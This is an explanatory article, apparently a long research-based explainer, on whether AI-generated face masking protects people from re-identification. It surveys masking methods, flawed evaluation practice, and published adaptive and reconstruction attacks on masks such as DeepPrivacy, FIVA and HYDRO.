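# Does AI-generated identity masking protect people from re-identification?

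## What is AI identity masking, and whom is it meant to protect?

AI identity masking replaces a person's face or other identifying traits with generated ones, so that others can watch a video or use a dataset without learning who is in it. Computer vision researchers mostly work on the face, and call the task face de-identification or face anonymisation. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods, dates the first dedicated technique to 1996, five years after the first successful demonstration of automatic face recognition. The early tools were blurring and pixelation, which remove expression, gaze and head tilt along with identity. Generated faces are attractive mainly because they can keep these features.

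Users want different things from AI identity masking. A witness on film, for example, wants viewers to see her feelings but doesn't want anyone to find her. *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) is a documentary about activists who help lesbian and gay Chechens escape persecution. One young woman in the film fears that her father, a Chechen government official, will kill her. The director, David France, promised the people he filmed that they would be "unrecognizable even to their mothers". According to Thomson in *Digital Disguise*, he had no idea then how he would do it. His team eventually filmed 22 volunteers and used machine learning to lay their faces over those of the 22 people who needed hiding. Other volunteers re-recorded the voices.

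Some broadcasters now use AI-generated faces to protect the people they interview. The Canadian programme W5 gave them to rape survivors and relatives, and told viewers in CP24's *The face isn't real, but her story is* (2025) that AI could not "unmask" them because the real face was no longer there. Netflix disguised two contributors to a film about the nurse Lucy Letby "either by request or due to court order", according to Mallikarjuna's *Who Is Lucy Letby?* (2026), published on the company's own site. The method is less clear, as PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026) found one account of fully generated figures and another of an overlay on real footage. Other filmmakers still hide speakers in darkness. *NAZA*, a documentary built on secret interviews with Israeli soldiers, shows them in silhouette with distorted voices, and The Film Verdict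 reports that one of them expects prison if anyone learns his identity.

Pedestrians filmed by a company that records street video, unlike the witness, never asked for a mask and will probably never know about it. The company has no interest in any one pedestrian. It wants footage that can teach a driving system, among other things, which way people are facing, and blurred heads are poor training data for that. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, ran a pose detector on their own street recordings before and after masking. Measured against its output on the originals, the detector's average precision was 54.1% on footage with blurred heads and 79.6% on footage with generated heads. The vendor brighter AI advertises "non-reversible synthetic face overlays" to this market, and its *Accelerating Autonomous Driving Using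 Visual Data While Mitigating Privacy Risks* says that the replacement reflects the original attributes, such as age, glance and emotion.

Laboratories that train face recognisers would rather have no real people in their data. They need huge numbers of faces, and for years researchers scraped them from the web without consent. Most of the best-known collections are no longer available from their original sources, though copies still circulate. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) count 25 synthetic datasets meant to replace them. A recogniser trained on the best of these reached 95.67% accuracy, compared with 94.70% for one trained on the scraped collection CASIA-WebFace, so a laboratory gives up little by switching.

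### How software compares two faces

A face recogniser uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of several hundred numbers, called a face embedding, and compares these embeddings rather than pixels. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. Several networks are built this way, including ArcFace, the one masking researchers use most.

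An embedding can be pictured as an arrow. To compare two faces, the software takes the cosine of the angle between their arrows *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two photographs of one person rarely score 1, because light, age and pose slightly change the arrow's direction. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a match. In *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025) chose a threshold that kept the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of comparisons between different people that are wrongly accepted as matches, at or below 0.1%. At that threshold, ArcFace still accepted 99.06% of the pairs showing the same person in a standard set of unmasked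 photographs.

A false match rate of 0.1% is fairly strict for checking one traveller against one passport, but a search through a million strangers at the same threshold would return about a thousand wrong faces. A searcher will therefore either raise the threshold or look only at the closest few results.

Linkage means connecting a masked record to another record of the same person, with or without a name, and embeddings make it easy. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who collects public photographs, stores an embedding for each, computes the embedding of the masked face and retrieves the stored photograph with the highest cosine similarity. If that photograph is on a page with a name, the attacker can move from linkage to re-identification, which is working out who the masked person is. Re-identification can also happen without software, as when a mother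 recognises her daughter in a masked image.

Membership inference is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to find out whether particular data, such as one man's holiday photographs, was used to train a model. The people it affects are usually not the people who appear in masked videos.

### How each kind of mask makes a face

Inpainting-based masking is the most cautious design. The software cuts the face out of the picture, and a generator fills the hole using the surroundings and perhaps a few landmarks, such as the five key points used by DeepPrivacy, a well-known example. *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) rates the privacy of this family as strong because the generator never receives the identity and so cannot pass it on. The rest of the picture is unchanged, but the original expression, gaze and age are lost, because five points fix the pose only roughly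 and carry no information about the other three.

Target-oriented masking starts from the opposite choice and feeds the original face to the generator. In HYDRO, a recognition network first computes the embedding of the original. The generator takes the photograph together with that embedding and produces a new face and a blending mask, which assigns each pixel a weight *m* between 0 and 1. The blended picture is then

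*m* × new face + (1 − *m*) × original photograph

so that wherever *m* is close to 0 the original pixels pass straight through. That is how background, hats and glasses survive. During training one penalty, 1 + cos(original, output), shrinks as the two embeddings point further apart, while others shrink as the output comes closer to the original in expression, pose and pixel values. The generator therefore learns to move away from a face and to stay near it at the same time. The family's promise is a natural face that keeps its expression and holds steady across video frames. Rosberg and colleagues warn that such generators can also carry over subtle traces of identity, and HYDRO adds a little random noise to the blended picture and then cleans it up with a second network in order to destroy them.

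Face swapping belongs here too. It takes the new identity from a second face and keeps the pose and expression of the original. *Welcome to Chechnya* used a related technique. The team filmed each volunteer speaking a sentence that contained the sounds of Russian, using nine cameras and lighting that copied the scenes in the film. Software then tracked the subject's face and applied the volunteer's features to it, matching each blink. W5's faces seem to belong here as well, since CP24 describes them as a blend of the survivor's real face and a synthetic one. If that is right, the assurance that the real face "simply isn't there anymore" describes only the output, because the real face was part of the input.

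GAN inversion masks a person's identity using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that makes images and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. The trained generator turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a face. The software finds the code that best reproduces the person's photograph, shifts it until the identity changes, and generates a picture from the shifted code. In the basic version, the original photograph influences the result only through the code, and none of its pixels remain. Attributes are therefore preserved only as well as the code captures them. Rosberg and colleagues say that methods of this kind produce realistic, high-fidelity faces but have trouble preserving glasses, hats, gender, ethnicity and even expression.

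Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and can then produce a new image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The starting point determines what information a diffusion mask receives from the original image. LDFA, an early diffusion mask for driving scenes, repaints the facial region with an off-the-shelf image generator. Buettner and colleagues start from a heavily blurred head, which retains coarse light and colour, and guide the generator with the estimated pose of a template head so that the real skull's shape does not influence the result. They also create one reference face for each tracked pedestrian to keep the new identity stable from frame to frame. The generator repaints the whole head and leaves the clothes, body and street unchanged. The method aims to produce a lifelike face that suits the scene, but it adds about four seconds of processing per frame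 on a good graphics card.

Perception-preserving masking reverses the usual aim of masking. It is meant for someone who wants friends, but not face-search engines, to recognise her in holiday photographs. One method makes small changes to the pixels so that a face recogniser computes the wrong embedding. Another, used by the PerceptFace system, generates a face with a different embedding while changing its appearance as little as possible. Both start from the complete photograph and keep nearly everything a person would use to recognise her.

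Some identity masks are reversible. Labarbarie and colleagues run a diffusion model in reverse to turn the original photograph into what looks like pure noise, using fixed steps that anyone with the model can retrace. A secret 128-bit key then determines which noise values in the facial region change sign, and the model turns the altered noise into a new face, leaving the hair and background unchanged. Someone with the key can reverse the sign changes and recover a close likeness of the original, whereas a wrong key should produce a realistic face of someone else. Earlier systems such as RiDDLE apply a password to a GAN's latent code. Reversible masks are designed to give only conditional protection, since the identity has to survive in some form for the key to restore it.

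Wholly synthetic faces have no original face to hide. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, trained a model on about 50,000 embeddings of real faces to produce new ones. A second model, Arc2Face, renders each new embedding as a face, and other generators place that face in about ten different scenes, for 150,000 images in all. Other laboratories create many pictures of one invented person by separating identity from style, as *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) explains for the dataset DCFace, or by rendering 3D models. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe synthetic data as "inherently preserving privacy". Karpukhin and colleagues make the more careful claim that their method reduces direct reliance on real people's images.

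### Who might be looking

Wei and colleagues define de-identification as hiding a person from both software and human observers. They note that most methods assume the opponent is a strong face recogniser. That assumption fits a web scraper, who collects millions of pictures without targeting anyone in particular. Guo and colleagues also assume that the scraper can run the masking tool on public photographs and train a model on the results, which makes him an adaptive attacker. This seems fair, since attackers can use any tool that ordinary people can.

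Acquaintances can recognise someone from personal knowledge, without a database. Software scores are little help in judging whether a sister or a colleague would recognise someone, and few promises of protection cover acquaintances. Buettner and colleagues address them in a limited way, cautioning that their system's setting, which leaves faces under 8 pixels across unblurred, does not guarantee protection from recognition by acquaintances. France's promise about mothers went much further. Thomson describes a trial in which 109 students compared possible disguises, and a version that showed the subjects' real eyes did badly because it looked creepy. She mentions no trial with anyone who knew the subjects.

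Whoever holds the masked data may also have the originals. For example, an employee of a mapping company can compare masked frames with the raw ones. Buettner and colleagues include such an attacker in their tests. Guo and colleagues consider a service provider that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the protected images its customers send, though they study face login systems, not masked video.

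A state can be any or all of these, and it may also be the party able to reverse the mask. Labarbarie and colleagues cite criminal investigations as a reason for reversible masks. A reversible mask may be sensible for a witness to a street robbery, but a key that officials could demand would defeat the purpose of masking the young woman in *Welcome to Chechnya*, whose father works for the government she is fleeing.

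### The people in the training data

Identity masking is meant to protect the person behind the mask, but the people whose photographs trained the generator may also be exposed. Labarbarie and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on 70,000 faces, and the 50,000 embeddings behind SynthFaces also came from photographs of real people. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) describes the privacy benefit of synthetic faces as something researchers "believed", then discusses identity leakage, the possibility that a synthetic face retains enough of a real person's face to be matched to it.

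Face swapping can also expose the donor, the person whose face is used as the mask. Wei and colleagues require that a masked face match nobody else, so that no stranger is blamed for what the masked person says or does. Using a real volunteer's face deliberately breaks that rule. The 22 activists whose faces were used in *Welcome to Chechnya* agreed to this.

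## How are masks tested, and why can a passing score mislead?

Researchers usually test a mask by applying it to photographs of known people and reporting how rarely an ordinary face recogniser still matches the masked faces to the originals at a chosen threshold. The recogniser nearly always comes from another laboratory, which trained it only on clear photographs of unmasked faces.

Generated masks can do very well on this test. Labarbarie and colleagues tested three earlier reversible masks, RiDDLE, G²Face and iFADIT, at an FAR of 0.1%. Recognisers that matched 91% to 99.6% of the unmasked pairs matched only 0.1% to 1.7% of the masked ones. *NullFace* (2025), which presents a newer mask, reports rates of 0.08% and 0.11% on two sets of portraits. At an FAR of 0.1%, strangers' faces match 0.1% of the time, so a mask that scores 0.1% leaves faces no closer to their originals than strangers'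 faces are, at least for that recogniser. At 1.7%, masked faces still match their originals 17 times as often as strangers' faces do.

### How the set-up changes the score

The same mask can pass in one laboratory and fail in another. In *FDeID-Toolbox*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) compared 17 masks, including G²Face, using the same public photographs and FAR as Labarbarie and colleagues. Their recognisers matched 76% to 88% of the faces that G²Face had masked. They re-implemented every mask and used slightly different recognisers, but a different version of ArcFace is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. More probably, the two teams ran the mask with different settings, and a reader could not tell this from either table alone.

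Scores can mislead partly because researchers copy match thresholds from one another. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined thirteen perception-preserving masks, which are meant to stop software, but not friends, from recognizing a person. Ten were tested with the same four thresholds, which researchers have reused since 2021 without saying where the values came from. These thresholds are supposed to give a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%, but on whole photographs the actual rate was 2.3% to 5.4%.

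Most of these tests also used unrealistic images, giving the recogniser the whole photograph or a rough box around the head. A working recogniser first finds the face, straightens it using five landmarks and crops it. When Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same protected files through these steps, the success rate of one standard method fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of a sturdier one fell only from 92.9% to 86%. These figures apply to small pixel changes, whose effect depends on the exact grid of pixels that reaches the recogniser. They don't show how well a wholly new face would work.

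A mask that passes on ordinary pictures may also fail on deliberately altered ones. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, tested FIVA, a target-oriented mask with a face recogniser inside it. At an FAR of 0.1%, six recognisers matched an average of 0.17% of the masked faces to the original person. The team then altered the original pictures to confuse FIVA's internal recogniser before masking them, and the average rose to about 20%. When they computed the alterations from a different recogniser, it rose to at most 8.9%. The attack requires altering the picture before it is masked, so someone who handles the raw footage could carry it out, but someone who has only the finished video could not.

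### What the attacker knows

The usual test assumes an attacker who ignores the masking. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues give the example of a mask that cuts every face into tiles and always shuffles them in the same order. An ordinary recogniser would fail completely, so the mask would get a perfect score, although anyone who noticed the pattern could put the tiles back in order.

Newton, Sweeney and Malin named two basic attackers, naive and parrot, in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Face Images* (2005). The two attackers differ in how they handle enrolment, which means giving the recogniser labelled photographs of each person it may have to identify. A naive attacker enrols unmasked photographs and then submits a masked one. A parrot attacker masks the labelled photographs first, so that the recogniser compares masked faces with masked faces. *Concealing the identity of faces in oblique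 images* (2018) adds the reconstruction attack, in which the attacker tries to restore the face before searching for it.

*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) explains that speech researchers later divided the parrot attacker into two types. A semi-informed attacker knows which masking method someone used, and an informed attacker also knows its exact settings. Some authors use "parrot" and "informed" interchangeably, but all of these attackers adapt to the mask.

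An attacker can go further than enrolling masked examples by retraining the recogniser itself. A modern recogniser learns which facial features to measure from photographs of thousands of other people. If the attacker masks those photographs and retrains the recogniser on them, the recogniser can learn which features survive the mask. The photographs don't need to include any targets, so the attacker can use a public research collection.

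Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Masking researchers don't always follow it. *NullFace* describes one attempt to undo its mask by applying the identity change a second time, after which re-identification rose from 0.08% to 0.31% on one set of portraits and from 0.11% to 0.35% on the other. The paper attributes these still-low rates partly to attackers not having the mask's settings, and the trial did not use a retrained recogniser.

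### What happened when recognisers adapted

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it matters whether an attacker adapts to the mask. The study began with a survey of 49 papers on masking voices, faces, gaits and other traits. Only eight papers trained a recogniser on masked data, and 37 relied on a single recogniser. One considered whether an attacker could reverse the mask, but only in theory.

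The face experiments used 1,000 people chosen at random from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, with 8 to 20 pictures of each. Three quarters of each person's pictures were used for enrolment and the rest for testing. Pictures of another 9,000 people were used for retraining. The ten masks ranged from a black bar over the eyes to two generators, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. The researchers chose settings at which recognition started low, so that any rise would show, and they warn that the results are therefore not a fair ranking of the masks.

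A random guess among 1,000 people is right 0.1% of the time. Without retraining, every recogniser stayed below 30% on nine of the ten masks, even after enrolling masked pictures. On the tenth, Fawkes, which makes small pixel changes, most recognisers reached 30% to 60%. The team then retrained ArcFace on masked photographs of the other 9,000 people. Accuracy passed 60% for blur, Fawkes and a mask that scatters random pixels over the face. It stayed below 30% for only three masks: CIAGAN, k-Same-Pixel (which averages several people's faces) and a mask that samples pixels at random.

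DeepPrivacy was not among those three, which is surprising because its generator never receives the original face. The retrained recogniser must have identified people from the rest of the crop, such as the hair or the outline of the head, or from the landmarks that set the pose.

Retraining did not always help. It made almost no difference against k-Same-Pixel, and the naive attacker did best against CIAGAN. Hanisch and colleagues suspect that ArcFace learned little of use from CIAGAN's training pictures because CIAGAN put a different face into each one. Against most of the other masks, a partly masked training set worked about as well as a fully masked one, so adapting may take less effort than it seems.

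The gait experiment was smaller, but its result was starker. It used recordings of 57 people who each walked 20 times wearing markers that let cameras track 52 points on the body in three dimensions. On the unmasked recordings, recognisers identified the right walker 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the recogniser. The team then masked the recordings in six ways: keeping only the legs, keeping only the head, keeping only the change from one frame to the next, and adding random noise at three strengths.

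A recogniser trained on clear recordings did no better than chance, about 1.8%, on all six masks, so the usual test would have rated every mask perfect. Training on masked recordings raised recognition above chance for most of the masks, and recognition was best when the mask had left the legs or the changes between frames intact. Only the heaviest noise reliably kept the walkers from being recognised. At the two lighter noise strengths, recognition was best when a quarter of the training recordings were masked and worst when all of them were, so an attacker would have to find the right mixture by trial. The experiment did not measure whether the noisy recordings were still useful.

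### Why a small group is the harder test

Researchers test face recognisers on large crowds of similar people because recognisers struggle there. Masking researchers use the same collections, but a large crowd also makes a masked person harder to pick out, so masks score better than they would in a small group. Suppose a mask hides everything except traces of a wide jaw and dark hair. That description may fit 80 people in a crowd of 1,000 but only one in a group of five.

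Hanisch and colleagues tested this by repeatedly halving their 1,000 people until only three were left, with ten random groups at each size. For most masks, accuracy rose as the groups shrank, by more than the better odds of a lucky guess could explain. They then formed groups from the people a recogniser identified most easily through the mask. For groups of between 15 and 500, this raised average accuracy by more than 10% over the best random group. With k-Same-Pixel, which had held up best, accuracy in a group of three rose from about 60% for random people to about 90% for chosen ones, compared with 33% for guessing.

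That 90% reflects the risk to the unluckiest users, not to an average person, because the easiest targets were picked after seeing how well the mask hid them. The same method brought no gain for gait, probably because there were only 57 people to choose from. Small groups are still realistic, since an attacker often knows something else about the person, such as where the camera stood or which device sent the file, and each extra clue shortens the list of candidates.

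### What a match is worth

The size of the gallery, the collection of named photographs that an attacker searches, also decides how far he can trust a match. Let *N* be the number of people in the gallery, *f* the false acceptance rate, and *t* the chance that the recogniser matches the masked person to her own photograph. If she is in the gallery, the expected share of matches that are right is

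*t* / (*t* + (*N* − 1) × *f*)

With a gallery of a million people, an FAR of 1 in 100,000 and a *t* of 80%, a search will return about 10 strangers and, on average, 0.8 correct matches, so a given match is right about 7% of the time. If the attacker knows the masked person's town and trade, and can narrow the gallery to 500 people, the expected number of strangers drops to 0.005. A match is then right about 99% of the time, even though the mask and the recogniser haven't changed.

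A better mask lowers *t*, which is the number that the usual test reports. It does much less to make a match doubtful:

| People in gallery | Chance of matching the right person | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 10 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 10 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 80% | 0.005 | 99% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.005 | 94% |

If a mask is ten times better, an attacker searching a gallery of 500 people gets a match one-tenth as often, but can still trust a match when they get one.

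This calculation assumes that she is in the gallery. If the attacker's clues are poor and she has only a 1% chance of being among the 500, a match is right about 62% of the time (with *t* back at 80%). The 7% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. Such a low rate protects her from someone who must act on a single match, such as an automatic system that sends out accusations, but a police force with eleven names can check all of them.

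### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Hanisch and colleagues assume an attacker who has the masking software, a list certain to include the right person, and labelled pictures of everyone on it. Most people who appear in masked footage will never face an attacker this well equipped. The assumption about the list is especially generous to the attacker. Stolerman and others, whom Hanisch and colleagues cite, argued that a realistic test of methods for identifying anonymous writers must allow for the true author being missing from the list of suspects. Many of the methods in that field failed when tests allowed for this.

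There is also evidence that adapting a recogniser to a mask can gain an attacker little. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) tested masks that add random noise in measured amounts. A recogniser trained on the noisy pictures beat one trained on clear pictures when the noise was light, but did worse when it was heavier. The paper concludes that parrot attacks would give "little, if any, advantage" at the settings people would use in practice. *StyleID* (2022) makes a similar case for generated faces, correctly arguing that if the software picks each new face at random, an attacker who owns the same software can't guess which face it will pick. But he may not need to, because traces of the old face would be enough, and the paper tested for those with three ready-made recognisers that had not adapted.

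The worst case is therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk. If researchers run the usual test properly, it is a fair guide for a pedestrian who passes a mapping car and whom nobody is looking for. It is the wrong guide for the young woman in *Welcome to Chechnya*, because someone who wanted to find her would have had a strong motive and probably a short list of candidates, and would have needed to succeed only once. A film-maker also cannot recall a film when recognition software improves.

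The worst case also matters because people who are easy to pick out may be at risk even when the average user is safe. In *SEBA*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) argue that a mask must protect everyone who relies on it, especially outliers, who may be the most vulnerable. A mask that works for 99% of a million pedestrians still fails for 10,000, and an average score doesn't show whether those are mostly people with unusual faces. A company that advertises its masks as irreversible is making a promise about the worst case, so it is reasonable to test them for it.

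### Have newer benchmarks caught up?

SEBA is free software that tests masks against an adaptive attacker. It trains recognisers on masked pictures, selects people who are easy to tell apart and can try to reverse the mask before recognition. In a trial with 100 such people from CelebA, strong blurring or a large bar over the eyes cut recognition to below 40%, and in some cases below 30%. DeepPrivacy produced far more natural faces but hid people less well. Every result was far above the 1% expected from guessing.

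Few later tests have followed it. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) assumes a "strong adversary", but this attacker has only clear photographs and a ready-made ArcFace recogniser, like the naive attacker of 2005. *FDeID-Toolbox* standardises testing in a field where every team had its own test, but it uses three ready-made recognisers and no retrained one. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026) says that evaluation in this field is often only partial and that the first comprehensive methods are just starting to appear.

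The largest recent comparison, *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve masks on 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people, balanced by sex and ethnicity, again using three ready-made recognisers. At an FAR of 0.1%, only three masks stopped more than 90% of faces from matching their originals, and the other nine stopped no more than 27%. Testing with a naive attacker can therefore show that a mask fails, but it is much less useful for showing that one works. The paper warns against reading its score as a guarantee against human observers or future recognisers.

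TIP-IM ranked first overall, hiding 93% of faces with slight pixel changes. Seven months earlier, three of the same researchers had found in *FDeID-Toolbox* that recognisers still matched 79% to 93% of TIP-IM faces in one collection at the same FAR. The difference may come from TIP-IM's settings, which control how strongly it alters a picture. Guo and colleagues also tested TIP-IM, but first trained their attacker on its output. The attacker then found the right person in a gallery of 107,676 about nine times out of ten.

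## Can the original face be recovered from a masked one?

A reconstruction attack restores a masked face before searching for it. Its success depends mostly on whether the generator received the original face. In published tests, trained attacks have recovered most faces from masks that reshape the original, but few from masks that remove the original before generating a new face.

### One attack on fifteen masks

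Engineers had long built tools that each undo one kind of image damage, such as blur. *Fantômas*, by Todt and colleagues (final version 2024), tested a single trainable attack against 15 masking methods, from a black bar over the eyes to the generators DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. The attacker doesn't need to know how a mask works. He applies it to photographs of people unrelated to the target, then trains a network on the pairs of original and masked images. In the main experiment, the pairs came from photographs of 4,500 people in the CelebA collection, and another 300 people were the targets.

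Such a network can work in two ways. Inversion undoes what the mask did. If a mask always shuffles tiles in the same order, for example, the network can put each one back, with nothing lost. Reconstruction uses what faces have in common to fill in what the mask removed. A person's eyes are usually the same colour, for instance, and the network can infer their position from the rest of the face. Because reconstruction involves guessing, the result always differs a little from the original. A trained network combines the two methods as the mask requires.

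The attack at least partly reversed 11 of the 15 masks. It made shuffled pictures almost as recognisable as clear ones. It did the same for pictures in which the mask had turned scattered pixels grey, since the neighbouring pixels show roughly what colour is missing. It partly recovered blurred and pixelated faces. The four masks that resisted were DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and two that average the target's face with other people's faces. Recognition after the attack never exceeded 15% for these four.

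A random guess among 300 people is right 0.3% of the time, so 15% would still be a serious leak. But the restoration probably contributes little to that figure. Against DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN and one of the averaging masks, an attacker did better by enrolling masked photographs without restoring them. Todt and colleagues suspect that a badly restored face causes more recognition errors than a missing one. The recognisable part of a DeepPrivacy picture is therefore probably what surrounds the face, as it seemed to be in the retraining experiments.

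The experiments also suggest that an attacker doesn't need real photographs to train a network, because one trained on computer-generated faces worked about as well on real celebrities for most masks. But the attacker does need to train it on the right mask. A network trained to undo one strength of blur did best at that strength and got worse the further the blur was from it. A film-maker who masks witnesses with private, purpose-built software therefore has an advantage over a company whose product anybody can try, but only while the software stays private.

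Todt and colleagues deliberately kept their network simple so they could understand why it succeeded. They trained it to restore the picture's appearance, with no reward for restoring the identity. They acknowledge that a more advanced attack might recover more. They did not test any target-oriented masks.

### Masks that start from the original face

*FIVA* (Rosberg, Aksoy and colleagues, 2023) presented the first thorough attack on target-oriented masks, together with a new mask of that kind, which the attack undid. This attacker also collects pairs of original and masked faces without access to the mask's inner workings. He then uses them to train a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture and rebuilds it, carrying fine detail directly from the shrinking stage to the rebuilding stage. Training rewards the network for matching both the original's pixels and its face embedding, whereas the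 attack in *Fantômas* did not reward matching the embedding.

Before the attack, a recogniser matched at most 0.2% of the faces masked by FIVA or by two face-swapping systems, SimSwap and FaceDancer. After the attack, it matched 99.4% to 99.9%. The paper marks the attack as not applicable to DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN.

Rosberg and colleagues think that the generator leaves a regular pattern in the picture, too faint to see, which an attack network can use to reconstruct the original. In support of this, their attack network changed almost nothing when they gave it unmasked photographs. A network that had only learned to draw plausible faces would have altered these as well. They also suggest using the attack network to detect deepfakes, since a picture that it changes a lot has probably been manipulated.

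FIVA also revealed a leak that requires no reconstruction. If a designer trains a mask to make the new embedding as different as possible from the old one, the new embedding will point in exactly the opposite direction. An ordinary search will fail completely, but an attacker can recover the old embedding by reversing the new one. When Rosberg and colleagues let FIVA push faces away from the originals with no other guidance, a search with the reversed embedding found the right person 96.6% of the time.

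The remedy is to choose a masked embedding at right angles to the original rather than opposite it. An embedding of 512 numbers has only one opposite direction but countless perpendicular ones, so an attacker who knows that the mask chose a perpendicular direction learns very little. FIVA picks such a direction from a set of blended embeddings, each made from two other people, and the reversed search then identified nobody. A strongly negative similarity score is therefore not proof of strong privacy.

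### The HYDRO experiments

In September 2026, Rosberg and colleagues published a much larger comparison alongside HYDRO, a target-oriented mask designed to resist reconstruction. They attacked seven masks, training a separate U-Net against each, and tested on ten frames from each video in the FaceForensics++ collection. Before the attack, five recognisers never or almost never found the original person behind a RiDDLE, FIVA or HYDRO mask. The table gives the average share of people the recognisers found after the attack, at three false acceptance rates.

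| Mask | Found at FAR 0.1% | Found at FAR 0.01% | Found at FAR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| G²Face | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| SimSwap | 97% | 88% | 79% |
| FIVA | 94% | 82% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 5% | 2% |

FIT, G²Face and RiDDLE are reversible by design. An attacker could also reverse SimSwap, FaceDancer and FIVA most of the time, although they weren't designed to be reversible.

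The right-hand column makes several masks look better than they are because it averages five recognisers, while an attacker can use whichever works best. At the strictest setting, the older FaceNet found only 4% of FIVA's faces, but AdaFace found 94%. For HYDRO, the best recogniser found 4% at the strictest setting and 9% at the loosest.

On the other hand, the search was easier than a real one would usually be. The recognisers compared each restored face with frames from the same collection, where the light, haircut and camera were often the same. Someone with only an old photograph of the target would probably do worse. The easier search applies to every mask in the table, so it affects the percentages more than the ranking.

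HYDRO's defence lies in its noise and cleaning steps, which Rosberg and colleagues tested separately:

| Version of HYDRO | Found at FAR 0.1% | Found at FAR 0.01% | Found at FAR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| Light noise, not removed | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Light noise, then removed | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| Heavier noise, then removed | 8% | 5% | 2% |

Without the noise, HYDRO is as easy to reverse as its predecessors. The noise alone stops almost every match but badly damages the picture. Removing the noise afterwards makes the face look natural again but restores some of the identity. This may be partly because HYDRO then blends the cleaned face with the original photograph a second time. Wherever the blending weights favour the photograph, its pixels reach the final picture without having noise added to them.

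The paper's main resistance figures come from the heavier noise in the last row. Its main picture-quality figures match a slightly lighter setting, at which the attack found 10%, 6% and 2%. The difference is small, but a user can't get both sets of figures from one setting.

### Why the two studies agree

Generated faces were among the hardest to reverse in *Fantômas* but among the easiest in the HYDRO experiments. The results differ because DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN don't take the original face as input, whereas the target-oriented masking methods do.

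Information theory makes this more precise. Let *X* be the hidden face, *S* everything the generator receives and *Y* the masked picture. If the generator makes *Y* from *S* and random numbers alone, then

I(*X*; *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *S*)

where I(*X*; *Y*) is the amount of information that *Y* carries about *X*. This rule, called the data-processing inequality, holds for every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. For DeepPrivacy, *S* is the surroundings of the face and a few landmarks, so no attacker can learn more about the face from the finished picture than those already show. For a target-oriented mask, *S* includes the face itself, and the inequality promises nothing.

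RiDDLE falls between the two. It compresses the face into a latent code and works only from that code. This loses some detail, which may be why the attack identified 17% to 47% of people rather than nearly all of them.

However, a generator can receive a face without revealing it. The averaging masks in *Fantômas* start from the original face and still resisted the attack, because the original makes up only a small part of the average. HYDRO shows that noise can also remove most of the facial information that a generator lets through. A mask that receives the face therefore needs a convincing test of how much it leaks, since it lacks the built-in limit of a mask that never receives the face.

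The studies agree, but together they are not a controlled experiment. Neither FIVA nor HYDRO runs its stronger attack on DeepPrivacy, so part of the gap between the two families could come from the weaker attack in *Fantômas*. The inequality makes it unlikely that the weaker attack explains the whole gap.

If the faces that W5 gave to survivors really are blends of real and synthetic faces, they are the kind of mask that trained attacks reversed most easily. An attacker would still need W5's software, or a good imitation of it, to make training pairs. That is a real obstacle, but viewers heard a different reassurance.

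Cutting the face out loses its expression and gaze, but the result can still look natural. Todt and colleagues asked 450 people to rate masked pictures, and DeepPrivacy was the only mask that scored above average for naturalness and resisted their attack. DeepPrivacy would suit a bystander in a photograph better than a witness whose feelings the audience needs to see.

### Is recovery ever impossible?

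Rosberg and colleagues support HYDRO's results with a mathematical argument. Rearranging the equation for the cleaning step gives

masked face before noise = cleaned face + (*σ*/*α*) × (predicted noise − added noise)

where *σ* and *α* are fixed numbers that set the strength of the noise. To compute the left-hand side, an attacker needs the exact noise that HYDRO added and the exact noise that its second network predicted. He has neither, so the paper concludes that precise recovery is "unfeasible" and calls this a strong foundation for HYDRO's privacy protection.

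The conclusion is correct, but it concerns the left-hand side, an intermediate picture of the masked face before the noise was added. An attacker has no particular use for that picture. To identify the person, the attacker needs a face whose embedding meets the threshold for a match, and many different pictures would do.

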